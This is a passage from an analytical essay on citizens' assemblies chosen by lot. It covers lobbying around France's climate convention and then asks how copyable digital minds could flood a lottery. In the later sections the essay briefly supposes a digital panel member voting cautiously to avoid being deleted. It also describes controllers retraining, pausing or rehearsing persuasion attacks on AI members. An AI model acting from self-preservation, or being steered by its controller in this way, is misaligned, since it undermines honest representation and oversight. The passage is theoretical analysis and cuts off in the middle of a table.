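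*The deliberative imperative, a reconfiguration of negotiations between power and interest groups?*, by the political scientist Simon Baeckelandt, examines how some interest groups took part in the convention while others stayed away or were shut out, and relied on more traditional lobbying. Baeckelandt observed about 200 hours of hearings and discussions and interviewed 20 organisers and interest group representatives.

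Organised groups reached the members more easily than the general public did. Anyone could send in ideas through the convention's website, and about 3,400 contributions arrived, but the members made almost no use of them because they already had too much to read. They occasionally mentioned contributions that well-known organisations had published. The organisers withheld members' surnames by default, though members could go public, and encouraged them to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. The committee closed the group discussions and the drafting to outsiders to prevent outside influence, but only from the sixth session, when the proposals were nearly finished.

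In *Citizen's Assemblies and the issue of impartiality*, Baeckelandt and his colleague Dimitri Courant propose pluralism, transparency and fairness as tests for separating legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. An airline would seem to pass all three if it gave evidence in an open hearing where a critic of air travel also spoke, but it would not if it took a few assembly members to lunch.

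Business groups could complain that the convention was not pluralist enough. The activists who had called for it had seats on its governance committee, though business had seats too. In interviews for Pfeffer (2026), *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, a dissertation on climate assemblies, some people close to the process said the convention's members heard too little about the economy. If they are right, the organisers made it easier for industry lobbyists to tell ministers that the citizens had never considered the costs.

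### Lobbying after the vote

In June 2020 the members approved 149 proposals. Most passed with at least 85% of the vote, although lowering the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h got only 60%. A week later Macron accepted 146 of them. He rejected the speed limit, a 4% tax on company dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The members could have asked for a referendum on many of their proposals, but 60% to 80% of them voted against it. Some thought the public was less well informed than they were, or would vote for or against Macron rather than on the proposals. Many dreaded campaigning. Their decision left most of the proposals with ministers and members of parliament, whom the industries already knew.

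The most detailed account of what the industries did next comes from the Observatoire des multinationales, a campaigning watchdog openly hostile to corporate lobbying. In *Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?*, Verheecke and Petitjean (2021) argue that businesses didn't take the convention very seriously until its members published their proposals and Macron promised to pass them on. The industries then launched what the watchdog calls an all-out offensive.

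Airlines were the most vocal. Air France hired a lobbying firm to work on the convention's proposals, and the airlines' international association used a public relations company to oversee its campaigns in France and elsewhere. In October 2020, after the convention's members had voted, the aircraft-engine maker Safran invited some of them to visit a factory. A university research chair funded by the aviation industry produced a study that played down the environmental effects of flying.

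A motoring association started a petition against the proposals and claimed more than 400,000 signatures. It presents itself as the voice of ordinary drivers, but Verheecke and Petitjean report that companies provide about two-thirds of its budget. The food industry's trade association wrote a letter opposing a ban on advertising junk food, and the letter became public only because a campaign group obtained it. Verheecke and Petitjean also report, citing unnamed sources, that the television group TF1 lobbied against limits on advertising.

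Parts of the government took the industries' side. France's civil aviation authority estimated that a green tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and eliminate 70,000 jobs, and the industry quoted these figures widely. The agriculture ministry published a note criticising a proposed charge on synthetic fertilisers. Verheecke and Petitjean say that officials and industry representatives often went to the same universities, meet almost daily on consultative bodies and move between each other's organisations. The head of the car industry's lobby group, for example, was a former minister. The officials who receive an assembly's proposals already have these relationships with industry, which members can't build in their nine months of service.

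The public couldn't see much of this lobbying before parliament passed the climate law in July 2021. French lobbyists must declare their work in an official register, but only afterwards, and they had until April 2022 to declare what they had done in spring 2021. One firm that declared its work early said it had contacted several ministries about the proposals, but didn't name its client.

### How much of the convention survived

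Baeckelandt reports that environmental groups complained this lobbying had emptied the proposals of their essence, and Verheecke and Petitjean wrote in March 2021 that little remained of the members' original ambition. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives a more favourable count, finding that the government had implemented 20% of the 149 proposals (about 30) and another 51% (about 76) in modified form. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) reports that a further 22% (about 33) had been abandoned or not implemented.

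The count comes from people who want assemblies to succeed. The European Climate Foundation commissioned it, and Graham Smith, who co-wrote it, coordinates the foundation's network on climate assemblies. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, he says the convention had more effect than most commentators believe, but admits that many assemblies have disappointed their supporters.

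The proposals counted as "modified" include one that lost most of its effect. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The final rule applied only where the train took less than two and a half hours, which covered just a few routes, so most of the flights the proposal was meant to stop could continue. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 valid votes were zeros, apparently from people who gave zero on many questions as a protest. Without those votes, the average would still have been only about 4.2.

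A government may also adopt a proposal that it was already planning, in which case the assembly made no difference. Pfeffer and his colleagues therefore asked what would have happened without the assembly. They examined 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies, using about 400 documents and evidence from 76 insiders, including officials who had worked on the policies.

| Assembly | Who started it | Recommendations that changed policy |
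|---|---|---|
| France | The government | 48 (33%) |
| Berlin | A citizens' initiative | 2 (4%) |
| Austria | A citizens' initiative and the government | 1 (1%) |
| Scotland | Parliament | 0 |
| United Kingdom | Parliament | 0 |
| Germany | A civil-society group | 0 |

The French figure of 33% is much lower than the 71% of proposals that the government implemented in full or in part, which suggests France would have adopted many of them without the convention. The gap was even wider in Berlin, where the government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of the assembly's 47 recommendations, but Pfeffer and his colleagues found that only two had changed anything.

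### Lobbying, cost or politics?

Lobbying is only one possible reason why French ministers weakened or dropped so many proposals. Macron said he rejected the lower speed limit because he had made a similar mistake before the Yellow Vest protests, so he seems to have worried more about angering drivers than car makers. He rejected the tax on dividends because it would make France less competitive. Businesses make the same argument, but his government had already cut taxes for the rich and may have believed it without being lobbied. One proposed change to the constitution failed because Macron couldn't get enough support in parliament to hold a referendum.

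Other proposals clashed with European law, were too vague, or repeated decisions the government had already made. The pandemic also changed the politics of the climate law. Airlines and car makers were in serious trouble by the summer of 2020, and a minister could reasonably worry about their workers without being lobbied.

Which proposals survived doesn't settle the matter either. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. The industries wanted this, but a government afraid of more protests would also choose it. The government was also more responsive to detailed proposals, which lobbying doesn't obviously explain.

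The strongest evidence that lobbying mattered comes from the interviews in which Pfeffer and his colleagues asked why French recommendations had failed or been weakened. The most common answer was opposition from interest groups, ministries and members of parliament. One interviewee said that a proposal's fate "solely depended on whether the opposition was sufficiently violent and strong". But this answer groups together three kinds of opponent, whose reasons may have differed. If the agriculture ministry resisted a charge on fertiliser, for example, its officials might have been repeating what manufacturers had told them, or they might have thought the charge was a bad policy.

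The convention also helped the government win some fights with organised interests. France had been losing farmland and countryside to building for years, and the members proposed strict limits. The resulting law requires the country to halve the rate of loss and bring the net loss to zero by 2050. According to people whom Pfeffer and his colleagues interviewed, the convention strengthened the government against mayors and businesses who opposed the limits. Another said the convention had let the environment ministry win arguments with the economy ministry that it would probably have lost otherwise. Pfeffer and Newig, in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, warn that people often claim, on little evidence, that assemblies weaken lobbies. The French limits on building are one of the few good examples.

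Lobbyists probably weakened several of the French proposals, especially those whose costs fell on one well-organised industry, such as the flight ban. Nobody can yet say how many. In *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies*, Galván and Zografos (2023) noted that researchers knew little about how governments dilute or reject citizens' proposals. A better test would compare proposals that were equally expensive and detailed but faced different amounts of opposition from industry.

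Lobbying explains even less about the other five assemblies. A civil-society group organised the German one without any commitment from the politicians who would have to act on it. Austria's conservatives came to see the Austrian assembly as their Green coalition partners' project. Across the six assemblies, about four in ten of the recommendations that changed nothing had added little to what governments were already doing or planning. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, suggests that governments' procedures make it hard to take up assemblies' recommendations, and industries don't need to lobby against recommendations that governments will ignore.

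### Influence over the choices and the final report

Lobbyists might save themselves trouble by influencing what an assembly can recommend. The French members wrote their own proposals, but the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, mostly voted on options that experts had prepared. According to Demski and colleagues, the members who considered land travel chose between three visions of the future, called "Fast Action", "Change Cars and Driving", and "Reducing Travel". They split evenly between the first two, so the final report combined them. It recommended ending sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars between 2030 and 2035, and cutting car use by 2% to 5% per decade, rather than the 10% in the third option.

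Most of what the experts had written therefore became a recommendation, whichever of the first two futures the members preferred. The members also could not vote for one part of a future and against another. They could add their own ideas at the end, but had no new evidence. For example, most voted against bringing forward the 2050 net zero target, but nobody had presented the case for doing so.

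Under the British system, a car maker that wanted a mild result would have had to persuade only the few people who wrote the options, though Demski and colleagues don't suggest that any company influenced them. This is a practical version of the worry about who sets the agenda in a lottocracy. The French method is harder to control in this way, and it led members to propose strict rules on advertising. But it also produced more proposals that politicians disliked, so lobbyists had more allies in trying to stop those proposals.

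Interest groups can also share a building with citizens chosen by lot and write the final report themselves. The French convention met at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory chamber whose members represent unions, employers and associations. In 2020 the council ran a smaller experiment in which 28 randomly chosen citizens worked alongside a commission of more than 20 councillors on social mobility and fairness between generations.

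The councillors had far more experience, but they rarely tried to persuade the citizens. Most sat in on the citizens' discussions to listen and look for good ideas. They had little reason to do more, since the commission controlled its own conclusions. Up to six citizens could attend the commission's meetings, but usually only three or four did, and they said very little. The citizens' text appeared in the commission's report in a different colour, and few councillors could name an idea the commission had taken from it.

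Some councillors found the citizens useful. One who wanted a tax on large fortunes said he could press for it harder because the citizens also supported it. Another councillor could as easily ignore them on that subject and quote them on a different one. A 2021 law allows the council to involve citizens chosen by lot in more of its work, but France's constitutional court has said there must be fewer of them than councillors. As long as representatives of organised interests decide what goes into the report, they can quote the citizens selectively without having to influence them.

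### Why clean advisory assemblies prove little

If nobody has bribed or bullied the members of an advisory assembly, that doesn't show that lotteries resist money, because lobbyists may have thought the members weren't worth the effort. Governments have mostly given assemblies little power, so the assemblies available for study are the ones that lobbyists have least reason to approach. Pfeffer and Newig similarly argue that if political actors don't try to use an assembly, it is probably because they think it is irrelevant.

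Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry €300 million. If 1% of an assembly's recommendations change policy, as in Austria, keeping the rule out of the assembly's report is worth about €3 million to the industry. At the French rate of 33%, it is worth about €100 million, and if the assembly's decisions were binding, the full €300 million. With an advisory assembly, the industry can also wait for the recommendations and spend money only on fighting the ones it dislikes.

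By the watchdog's account, the French industries paid little attention to the convention at first and began lobbying hard once Macron had promised to act on its proposals. They then directed most of their effort at ministries, parliament and the press, because the decisions were being made there. This supports Landa and Pevnick's expectation that lobbyists will arrive when assemblies start to matter. It gives no direct evidence of how well the members would have resisted lobbying, because the lobbyists mostly bypassed them.

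A simple calculation shows how little a clean record is worth. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that lotteries protect members from lobbyists and that they don't. If lotteries do protect members, a weak assembly has a 99% chance of staying clean. If they don't, it still has a 95% chance, because hardly anyone tries to corrupt it. One clean assembly multiplies the odds that lotteries work by

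0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04.

Climate assemblies have met at national level about twenty times. If all twenty had stayed clean, the odds that lotteries work would rise to about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. If a powerful assembly had a 90% chance of staying clean when lotteries work and a 30% chance when they don't, a single clean one would raise even odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. These percentages are invented, but with numbers like them, one clean assembly with real power is better evidence than twenty clean assemblies without it.

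Corruption in a weak assembly would be much stronger evidence than its absence. On the same assumptions, a single corrupted advisory assembly would lower the probability that lotteries work from 50% to about 17%, because lobbyists would have succeeded where they had little reason to try.

A good test needs an assembly with power and somebody who stands to lose money from its decisions. Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to referendums that changed the law, but few companies had a commercial interest in either question. Climate policy is a better subject. In December 2025, a Dutch national assembly of 175 people gave the cabinet and parliament 23 proposals on subjects such as food waste and land use, according to IO+'s *Citizens climate assembly a test of political will to cooperate* (2025). Researchers could record who contacted the members before they voted and who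 contacted ministers afterwards. Because the assembly was advisory, they would probably learn more about the ministers than about the members.

The selection problem also affects the evidence against sortition. Ministers and parliament weakened the French flight ban. A binding assembly wouldn't have needed their approval, so the airlines would have had to persuade the 150 citizens instead. The convention doesn't show whether they would have succeeded, so critics couldn't use it to prove that money defeats assemblies in the end.

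## What copying digital minds does to a lottery

No country has let a digital mind enter a lottery for public office, so there are no council records, bribery games or lobbying registers to consult. The arguments here assume that some digital minds qualify to serve and that anyone with enough money can make more of them. Some consequences would then follow by simple arithmetic.

### Who could enter the draw

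Political theorists usually decide who should have a say by each person's relation to the state. Some would include everyone whose interests a decision affects, and others everyone who has to obey the law. Either test alone can include too much. A new dam affects a river, and New Zealand and India have made rivers legal persons, but nobody would enter a river in a lottery for the water legislature.

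Two further conditions exclude the river. An entrant should have interests that matter for its own sake, which philosophers call patiency. This usually requires some capacity for conscious experience, which a chess program probably lacks even though it pursues a goal. An entrant should also have agency, meaning that it can understand rules and follow them. A baby can't do this, although it experiences a lot. A more demanding view also requires an entrant to be able to judge whether the authority behind the rules is legitimate.

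A digital mind could easily have the right relation to the state, since laws already regulate AI and a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. It is much less certain that a computer could be conscious, or that a system that argues well about ethics is making moral judgements.

If a digital mind meets all three conditions, an exact copy will too, because it has the same capacities and lives under the same laws. A legislature can use the conditions to decide which kinds of mind should be eligible, but they don't limit the number of eligible minds.

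### Votes for sale by the million

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the number of digital minds could rise very quickly. People could keep building hardware for them as long as the minds' work paid for it, so population growth that would take humans centuries might take less than a human lifetime. Digital minds could then form an enormous majority. Ordinary democratic principles would entitle that majority to political control, including control of welfare payments and property law.

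Shulman and Bostrom judge which limits on digital minds would be fair by asking what people would accept if humans could multiply as easily. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict the practice. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Similar limits on digital minds might therefore be acceptable rather than prejudiced.

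In their later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a state must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They hold that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however each came to exist, but they don't think equal status always requires equal political power. A state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody has a reason to make them.

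### Buying chances in a fair draw

Imagine a country with 200 million adult humans and D digital minds. It draws a panel of 150 from all of them, and everyone has the same chance. Humans can then expect

150 × 200,000,000 ÷ (200,000,000 + D)

seats. The table assumes that each digital mind costs $1,000 a year to run, which is an invented figure.

| Digital minds | Seats humans can expect | Cost of running the digital minds for a year |
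|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 136 | $20 billion |
| 200 million | 75 | $200 billion |
| 2 billion | 14 | $2 trillion |
| 10 billion | 3 | $10 trillion |

The draw is fair in every row, but if one rich man has paid for all the digital minds, and they all want what he wants, he has bought a large share of the chances of being selected.

With 200 million loyal copies, he would have about a 47% chance of a majority on the panel, and with 300 million, about a 99% chance. A bigger panel wouldn't prevent this, because any group with more than half the pool becomes more likely to get a majority as the panel grows.

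He would need far fewer copies if many humans already agreed with him. If 45% did, 20 million copies would bring his side to half the pool. Unlike millions of bribed humans, loyal copies would have no wish to report him.

Elections would be just as vulnerable to copying. If every mind had a vote, 300 million identical voters would defeat 200 million humans every time. So copying removes the lottery's advantage over elections, but doesn't make a lottery worse than an election.

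### What a copy might cost

Few people or companies could spend $200 billion a year on influencing a panel, so a lot depends on whether copies get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has fallen 13-fold a year. They did the work for Epoch AI, a research group. If the cost of running a digital mind fell equally fast, 200 million copies would cost

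$200 billion ÷ 13² ≈ $1.2 billion

a year after two years. Many large companies could afford that.

The cost of running a particular mind might fall much more slowly, however. Epoch's estimate follows the cheapest system that can get a certain score, which is often a new and smaller one. A smaller system that does equally well on a physics exam wouldn't make the original mind cheaper to run. If that mind's software stayed the same, its cost would depend mainly on the price of computing power. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing power, which implies that computing power takes about six years to become 13 times cheaper.

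Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time. The cost of a newly achieved level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Using a different method, Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that AI companies' advertised prices, adjusted for the quality of their models, halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models do more computation for each task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

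| If the cost of a copy falls like | Yearly cost of 200 million copies after two years |
|---|---|
| the cost of a given benchmark score | $1.2 billion |
| the cost of a benchmark score first reached two years earlier | $9 billion |
| Zhu's quality-adjusted prices | $46 billion |
| the price of computing power | $85 billion |
| Zhu's price of a completed task | $200 billion |

None of these is the price of a digital mind, which might have to keep running and remembering all year, whereas a benchmark only requires answers to some questions. Bostrom and Shulman also think any significant degree of consciousness requires a significant amount of computation, which would set a minimum cost.

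But a buyer could cut costs without any new technology by running the copies slowly. Shulman and Bostrom, citing the economist Robin Hanson, expect a mind that runs twice as fast to need close to twice as much hardware. If this also holds at low speeds, a copy running at a hundredth of normal speed would cost about $10 a year, and 200 million of them would cost $2 billion. A copy saved on a disk and never run would cost almost nothing, so the law would at least have to exclude those.

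Some owners might get their entries free, because the copies' work would cover the cost of running them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents on the most capable models. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper limit of nearly 2 billion if the agents run on cheap models. An AI agent isn't necessarily a digital mind, but if a court ruled that ordinary agents were eligible, the companies running them could gain most of the seats without spending anything on politics.

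The price of an entry would also depend on the entry test. A buyer would look for the cheapest system that could pass, and a test that judged only behaviour would work much like a benchmark. The price might then fall about as fast as Epoch's figure after all.

### One entry for each family or each owner

A legislature could give a mind and all its copies a single entry in the lottery. A family of a million copies would then have the same chance as one human, and if it won, another draw could decide which member served. Participants in *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 online discussion about democracy among human minds copied into software, suggested a similar rule for voting, in which a person and their new copy would divide the original's voting power so that copying never created extra votes. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote.

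A buyer could get around this by making near-copies. He could give each a different name, accent and taste in music, but the same opinion about taxing oil. The legislature would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count as separate families. One participant in the 2013 discussion thought a required percentage of difference would be too easy to cheat. That seems right, because the buyer would choose what to change.

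A stricter rule could treat all descendants of one original as a family, however much they had changed. The buyer would then have to create new minds from scratch, which would probably cost far more than copying. But the rule could be very unfair. Identical twins each get a vote, even though they start with the same genes. Under this rule, two copies might spend thirty years apart, one as a nurse and the other as an engineer, and still have to share one chance.

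Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in another place. Sharing one lottery entry seems reasonable on the day of the copying, when the two have had identical lives, but it becomes harder to justify as their lives diverge.

Another option is to give each controller one entry, so that a firm running ten million digital minds has one entry for all of them. Officials wouldn't have to compare minds, but the firm could set up a separate company for each mind. If registering a company cost $100, this would add only a tenth to the cost of a mind that takes $1,000 a year to run.

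Officials could try to trace each company to the human who ultimately owned it. The buyer would then need millions of people to pose as owners, and he would have to pay them all and trust them to keep quiet. This would restore much of the protection of a lottery among humans, because every extra entry would again require another human.

He might avoid this by setting his minds free. A digital mind with no controller would presumably have its own entry, so he could train 200 million minds to share his views and then release them. Parents also try to pass on their politics, but only to a few children. A legislature could refuse entries to free minds, but it would then exclude the minds that nobody could alter or switch off.

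### Reserved seats

A legislature could also fix the number of seats for humans and for digital minds, much as quotas do for age groups. If a panel of 150 had 100 human seats and 50 digital ones, humans would keep their 100 seats no matter how many copies of digital minds anyone made.

This protects humans as a group, but a buyer who controlled nearly all the digital minds could still expect to get nearly all 50 digital seats. With all 50, he would need only 26 of the 100 human members for a majority. A faction with 30% of the human population would almost never win a majority on an all-human panel, but with 50 loyal digital members it would have about an 84% chance. If digital minds had only ten seats and humans had 140, that chance would fall below 0.01%.

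Reserving fewer seats for digital minds therefore gives more protection against the buyer, but it also lowers each digital mind's chance of serving. With 10 billion digital minds and 50 seats for them, a digital mind would have one chance in 200 million, compared with one in 2 million for a human. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used arguments similar to those for special human privileges to justify oppressing other groups. They still think some protection for humans could be a fair compromise, and compare it to the way societies support minorities whose needs are expensive.

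A buyer could also try to enter digital minds in the lottery as humans, especially if organisers recruited people online and never met them. The legislature would have to decide which seats were open to a human who had moved her mind into a computer.

### Making copies wait

One participant in the 2013 discussion suggested that copies, like children, should have to wait before they can vote. The delay would give them time to become different from the original. It would also stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards.

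The law would have to measure the wait in calendar years. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would have eighteen years of experience in less than a week.

An eighteen-year wait would be expensive if costs stayed the same. Running 200 million copies for eighteen years at $1,000 each would cost $3.6 trillion before any of them could enter. But if the cost fell 13-fold every year, the total would be

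$200 billion × (1 + 1/13 + 1/13² + …) ≈ $217 billion,

which is only about 8% more than the cost of the first year alone.

The copies might not become different either. Another participant pointed out that people could design minds to stay the same, and that these minds would have an advantage in the competition for power. A waiting period would still give officials time to notice 200 million new registrations, and the buyer would have to spend his money years before he knew what the panel would decide.

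An eighteen-year wait might hurt honest digital minds more than patient buyers. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push owners to delete old minds often and replace them with newer models. A mind that existed for only three years would never complete the wait, though it would have had to obey the law all its life.

### Proving that a mind is distinct

Most of these rules depend on a reliable register. A state can tell humans apart by their faces and fingerprints, and no human can be in two places at once. A digital mind has no such body. A password or digital signature can show that an applicant knows a secret, but an exact copy knows it too. A controller could also present one mind under a thousand names.

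Officials would therefore have to look inside the computers. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with digital minds would need to monitor even privately owned hardware. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime it finds and then erases its other memories of the visit, so that it can't reveal legitimate secrets. Everyone could examine the inspector's code. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that encryption may make some things easier to hide. A controller could move minds to a country that inspected less strictly, or between computers so that inspectors counted them twice.

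One participant in *Ideas wanted* compared a system of licences for copying minds to copyright law, which people break all the time. The participant feared that licensing would produce either a huge population of unlicensed copies without rights or an underground one that the government brutally suppressed. Another proposed that anyone who made an illegal copy should forfeit all their property and rights to the copy. This might deter some buyers, but the participant admitted that it wouldn't work if someone designed the copy to be servile, because the copy could then use its new property and rights as its maker told it to.

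Even a perfect register would only prevent fraud. If a buyer paid for 200 million real, distinct minds, the register would correctly list 200 million entrants. To stop him, a state would have to limit how many minds he could create. Shulman and Bostrom mention that it could require creators to deposit enough money to meet a new mind's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. A deposit would not stop a billionaire. Permits would work better if the state shared them out equally and banned their sale, because otherwise he could buy them from poorer people, much as rich men in Glarus bought offices from the winners of the lottery.

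### A lottery weighted by money

Designers of digital currencies already face a simpler version of this problem, because one person can open any number of accounts. Using many fake identities to take over a system is called a Sybil attack. The computer scientists Jing Chen and Silvio Micali designed the digital currency Algorand around a lottery that resists such attacks.

Algorand has no central bank to keep its records, so small committees of users, chosen by lot, have to agree on which payments are valid. Each user's computer combines her secret key with a public random number to find out whether she is on a committee. If she is, she can publish a proof that anyone can check without learning her key.

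If a lottery makes each person's chance of winning proportional to the money they hold in a particular currency, someone with 1,000 coins can expect the same number of places whether she keeps them in one account or spreads them over 1,000. Fake identities therefore gain her nothing. Copies of a digital mind wouldn't help her either, unless they had money of their own.

This makes sense for a currency, since the people who hold most of it have the most to lose if it fails. The design is secure as long as honest users hold more than two-thirds of the money. In a legislature, weighting the draw by wealth would defeat the purpose of the lottery. If the richest tenth of a country owned 60% of its wealth, they could expect 90 of the 150 seats, compared with 15 in an equal draw, and would have a majority without buying any copies.

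Algorand also keeps a committee's members secret from everyone else until they send their messages, and by then it is too late to bribe them. This secrecy could be useful without the weighting by money, but a political panel could copy it only if its members didn't have to meet before voting, which would rule out deliberation.

### Entries that money can't multiply

One participant in the 2013 discussion proposed replacing elected leaders with a mind built from everyone's memories. A woman who had lost a child could contribute that experience, and the leader would remember it. The builders would merge duplicate memories, so a million copies of one person would add hardly anything.

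A buyer could respond by giving each of his copies a different life in a simulated world and submitting all their memories. Someone would also have to decide which memories counted as duplicates and how to combine the rest. That person would have even more influence than the facilitators of a citizens' assembly, because the leader's memories would depend on those choices.

A simpler rule would create an entry only when a human is born. A woman who copied her mind into a computer would keep her one entry and share it with all her copies. A lottery among humans is hard to buy partly because new adults take so long to produce, and because parents can't be sure how their children will vote. This rule would preserve that protection, since a billionaire could pay for as many minds as he liked without gaining any extra entries, although he could still try to persuade or bribe the humans who had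 them.

The rule would also exclude every digital mind that didn't begin as a copy of a human, even one that had lived and worked among humans for fifty years and had no controller. A legislature could make exceptions for minds whose creation was as slow, expensive and unpredictable as bringing up a child. But a company would have a strong incentive to make the process faster and cheaper, and to learn to predict how the minds it made would vote while telling the regulator that it couldn't.

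## How humans and digital minds could serve on the same panels

Suppose a country has stopped people from buying extra entries by copying digital minds, and a fair draw has seated 75 humans and 75 digital minds on a panel about taxing computing power. If one firm runs the digital members' computers, it might still control half the panel. Even if nobody controlled them, the digital members might be so alike that their 75 votes expressed a single opinion.

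### Members whom somebody can switch off

A human member who is offered a bribe may report it, or take it and then vote as she likes. Someone who controls a digital member can avoid both risks by retraining it instead of bribing it. The controller could also pause a hostile digital member on the day of the vote and blame a power failure.

The controller of a digital mind might influence its vote without doing anything, because a mind that wants to go on existing and knows who can delete it has a reason to vote cautiously.

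Copying makes this worse because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, experimenters could use exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack that would work on every copy. Unlike a lobbyist trying to persuade a human, a controller could rehearse a hearing on a thousand copies of a digital member, find the argument that worked best and have an expert present it to the member.

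People once made a similar argument against letting the poor vote. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that very poor people had no will of their own. If tenants voted, their landlords would in effect have extra votes. The worry had some basis. British voters declared their choices in public until 1872, and after the 1868 election some Welsh landlords evicted tenants who had voted against their wishes. Parliament introduced the secret ballot rather than taking the vote away from tenants, so landlords could no longer tell how their tenants had voted.

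The secret ballot worked because a landlord couldn't find out how his tenant had voted. The controller of a digital panel member could search its memory for its vote, or question a saved copy of it. A controller that had altered the member beforehand wouldn't need to check. Excluding dependent digital minds is therefore easier to defend than excluding tenants was, but a state should still ask whether it could make those minds independent.

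Protecting a digital panel member from the firm that controls it could start with moving the member to public computers that the firm can't reach. The member would also need a guarantee that it could go on running after its service, much as many constitutions protect judges' salaries. Copying the member wouldn't be enough, because the firm would keep the original and could threaten to delete it. The firm would have to give up its power over every version.

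Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a mind can review and veto later changes. An official could wake a version of the member saved on the day of the draw and ask whether it accepts how the member has changed. But members are supposed to change their minds when they hear evidence, and the earlier version wouldn't have heard any. This check also fails if the controller instilled loyalty before the draw.

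Running digital members on public computers would also give the government control over them. To stop a minister from altering them, the state could divide the keys needed to do so among a court and the rival parties in parliament, so that any change would require all of them to agree. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar arrangement, in which parties that distrust each other could jointly build AI systems to enforce treaties. They warn that it fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect.

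### Seventy-five members, one opinion

Now suppose that the 75 digital members are free and honest but nearly identical. Treat each member's judgement as the right answer plus an error. If every error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average judgement of n members has an error with variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n.

For independent members ρ is 0, and the variance is σ² ÷ n. So n correlated members cancel out one another's errors only as well as

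n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. With 75 members and a correlation of 0.9, this is 75 ÷ 67.6, or about 1.1. Extra seats would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many members join.

Nobody can measure this correlation for digital minds yet, but researchers have measured it for language models that grade or classify text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. Li, Yu and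 Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 models were worth about two votes.

Other studies found higher and lower correlations. The average correlation among the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) was 0.206. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, found correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), repeated answers from a single model had correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, so 0.9 is a plausible figure for near-copies.

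| Kind of member | Correlation | Independent members that 75 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 75 |
| Ten AI judges grading answers | 0.206 | 4.6 |
| AI judges from different families | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| AI judges from one family | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Near-copies | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A random sample is useful because its members have different blind spots. If a misleading question has a 10% chance of fooling any given member, the chance that it fools a majority of 75 members is practically zero when their errors are independent, but about 10% when they are near-copies of one digital mind. A company could also test questions on one copy until it found a question that worked, and then expect to win nearly all 75 votes.

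A majority vote may miss what only a few panel members know. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, fewer than the best single model, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98%.

Organisers could choose members that differ from one another. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with weaker but less similar ones. The new panels had more varied errors and were slightly more accurate. A rule of one seat per model family would also stop any one firm from dominating the panel. But at the correlation that *SynthAVE* found between families, 75 members from 75 families would be worth only about three independent ones.

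If the digital population really is that uniform, 75 near-copies represent its opinions accurately, but one would too, and the other 74 seats add votes but no information. However similar their opinions, though, each mind has its own interests. A law that let owners delete them would threaten the existence of all 75.

### Four ways to share power

This section compares four arrangements a state could use to combine humans and digital minds on panels. Nobody has tried any of them, so the comparison rests on argument. Once the pool is settled, wealth can still influence the panels in four ways.

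| Design | Who gets the seats | Rewards and threats | What members hear | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed panel with fixed seats | Digital minds can't exceed their quota | Controllers can alter voting members | Digital members argue inside the room | Losers lobby whoever carries it out |
| Two panels that must agree | Neither group can outvote the other | Controllers can gain a veto | Lobbyists have to persuade both panels | A veto keeps the old law in force |
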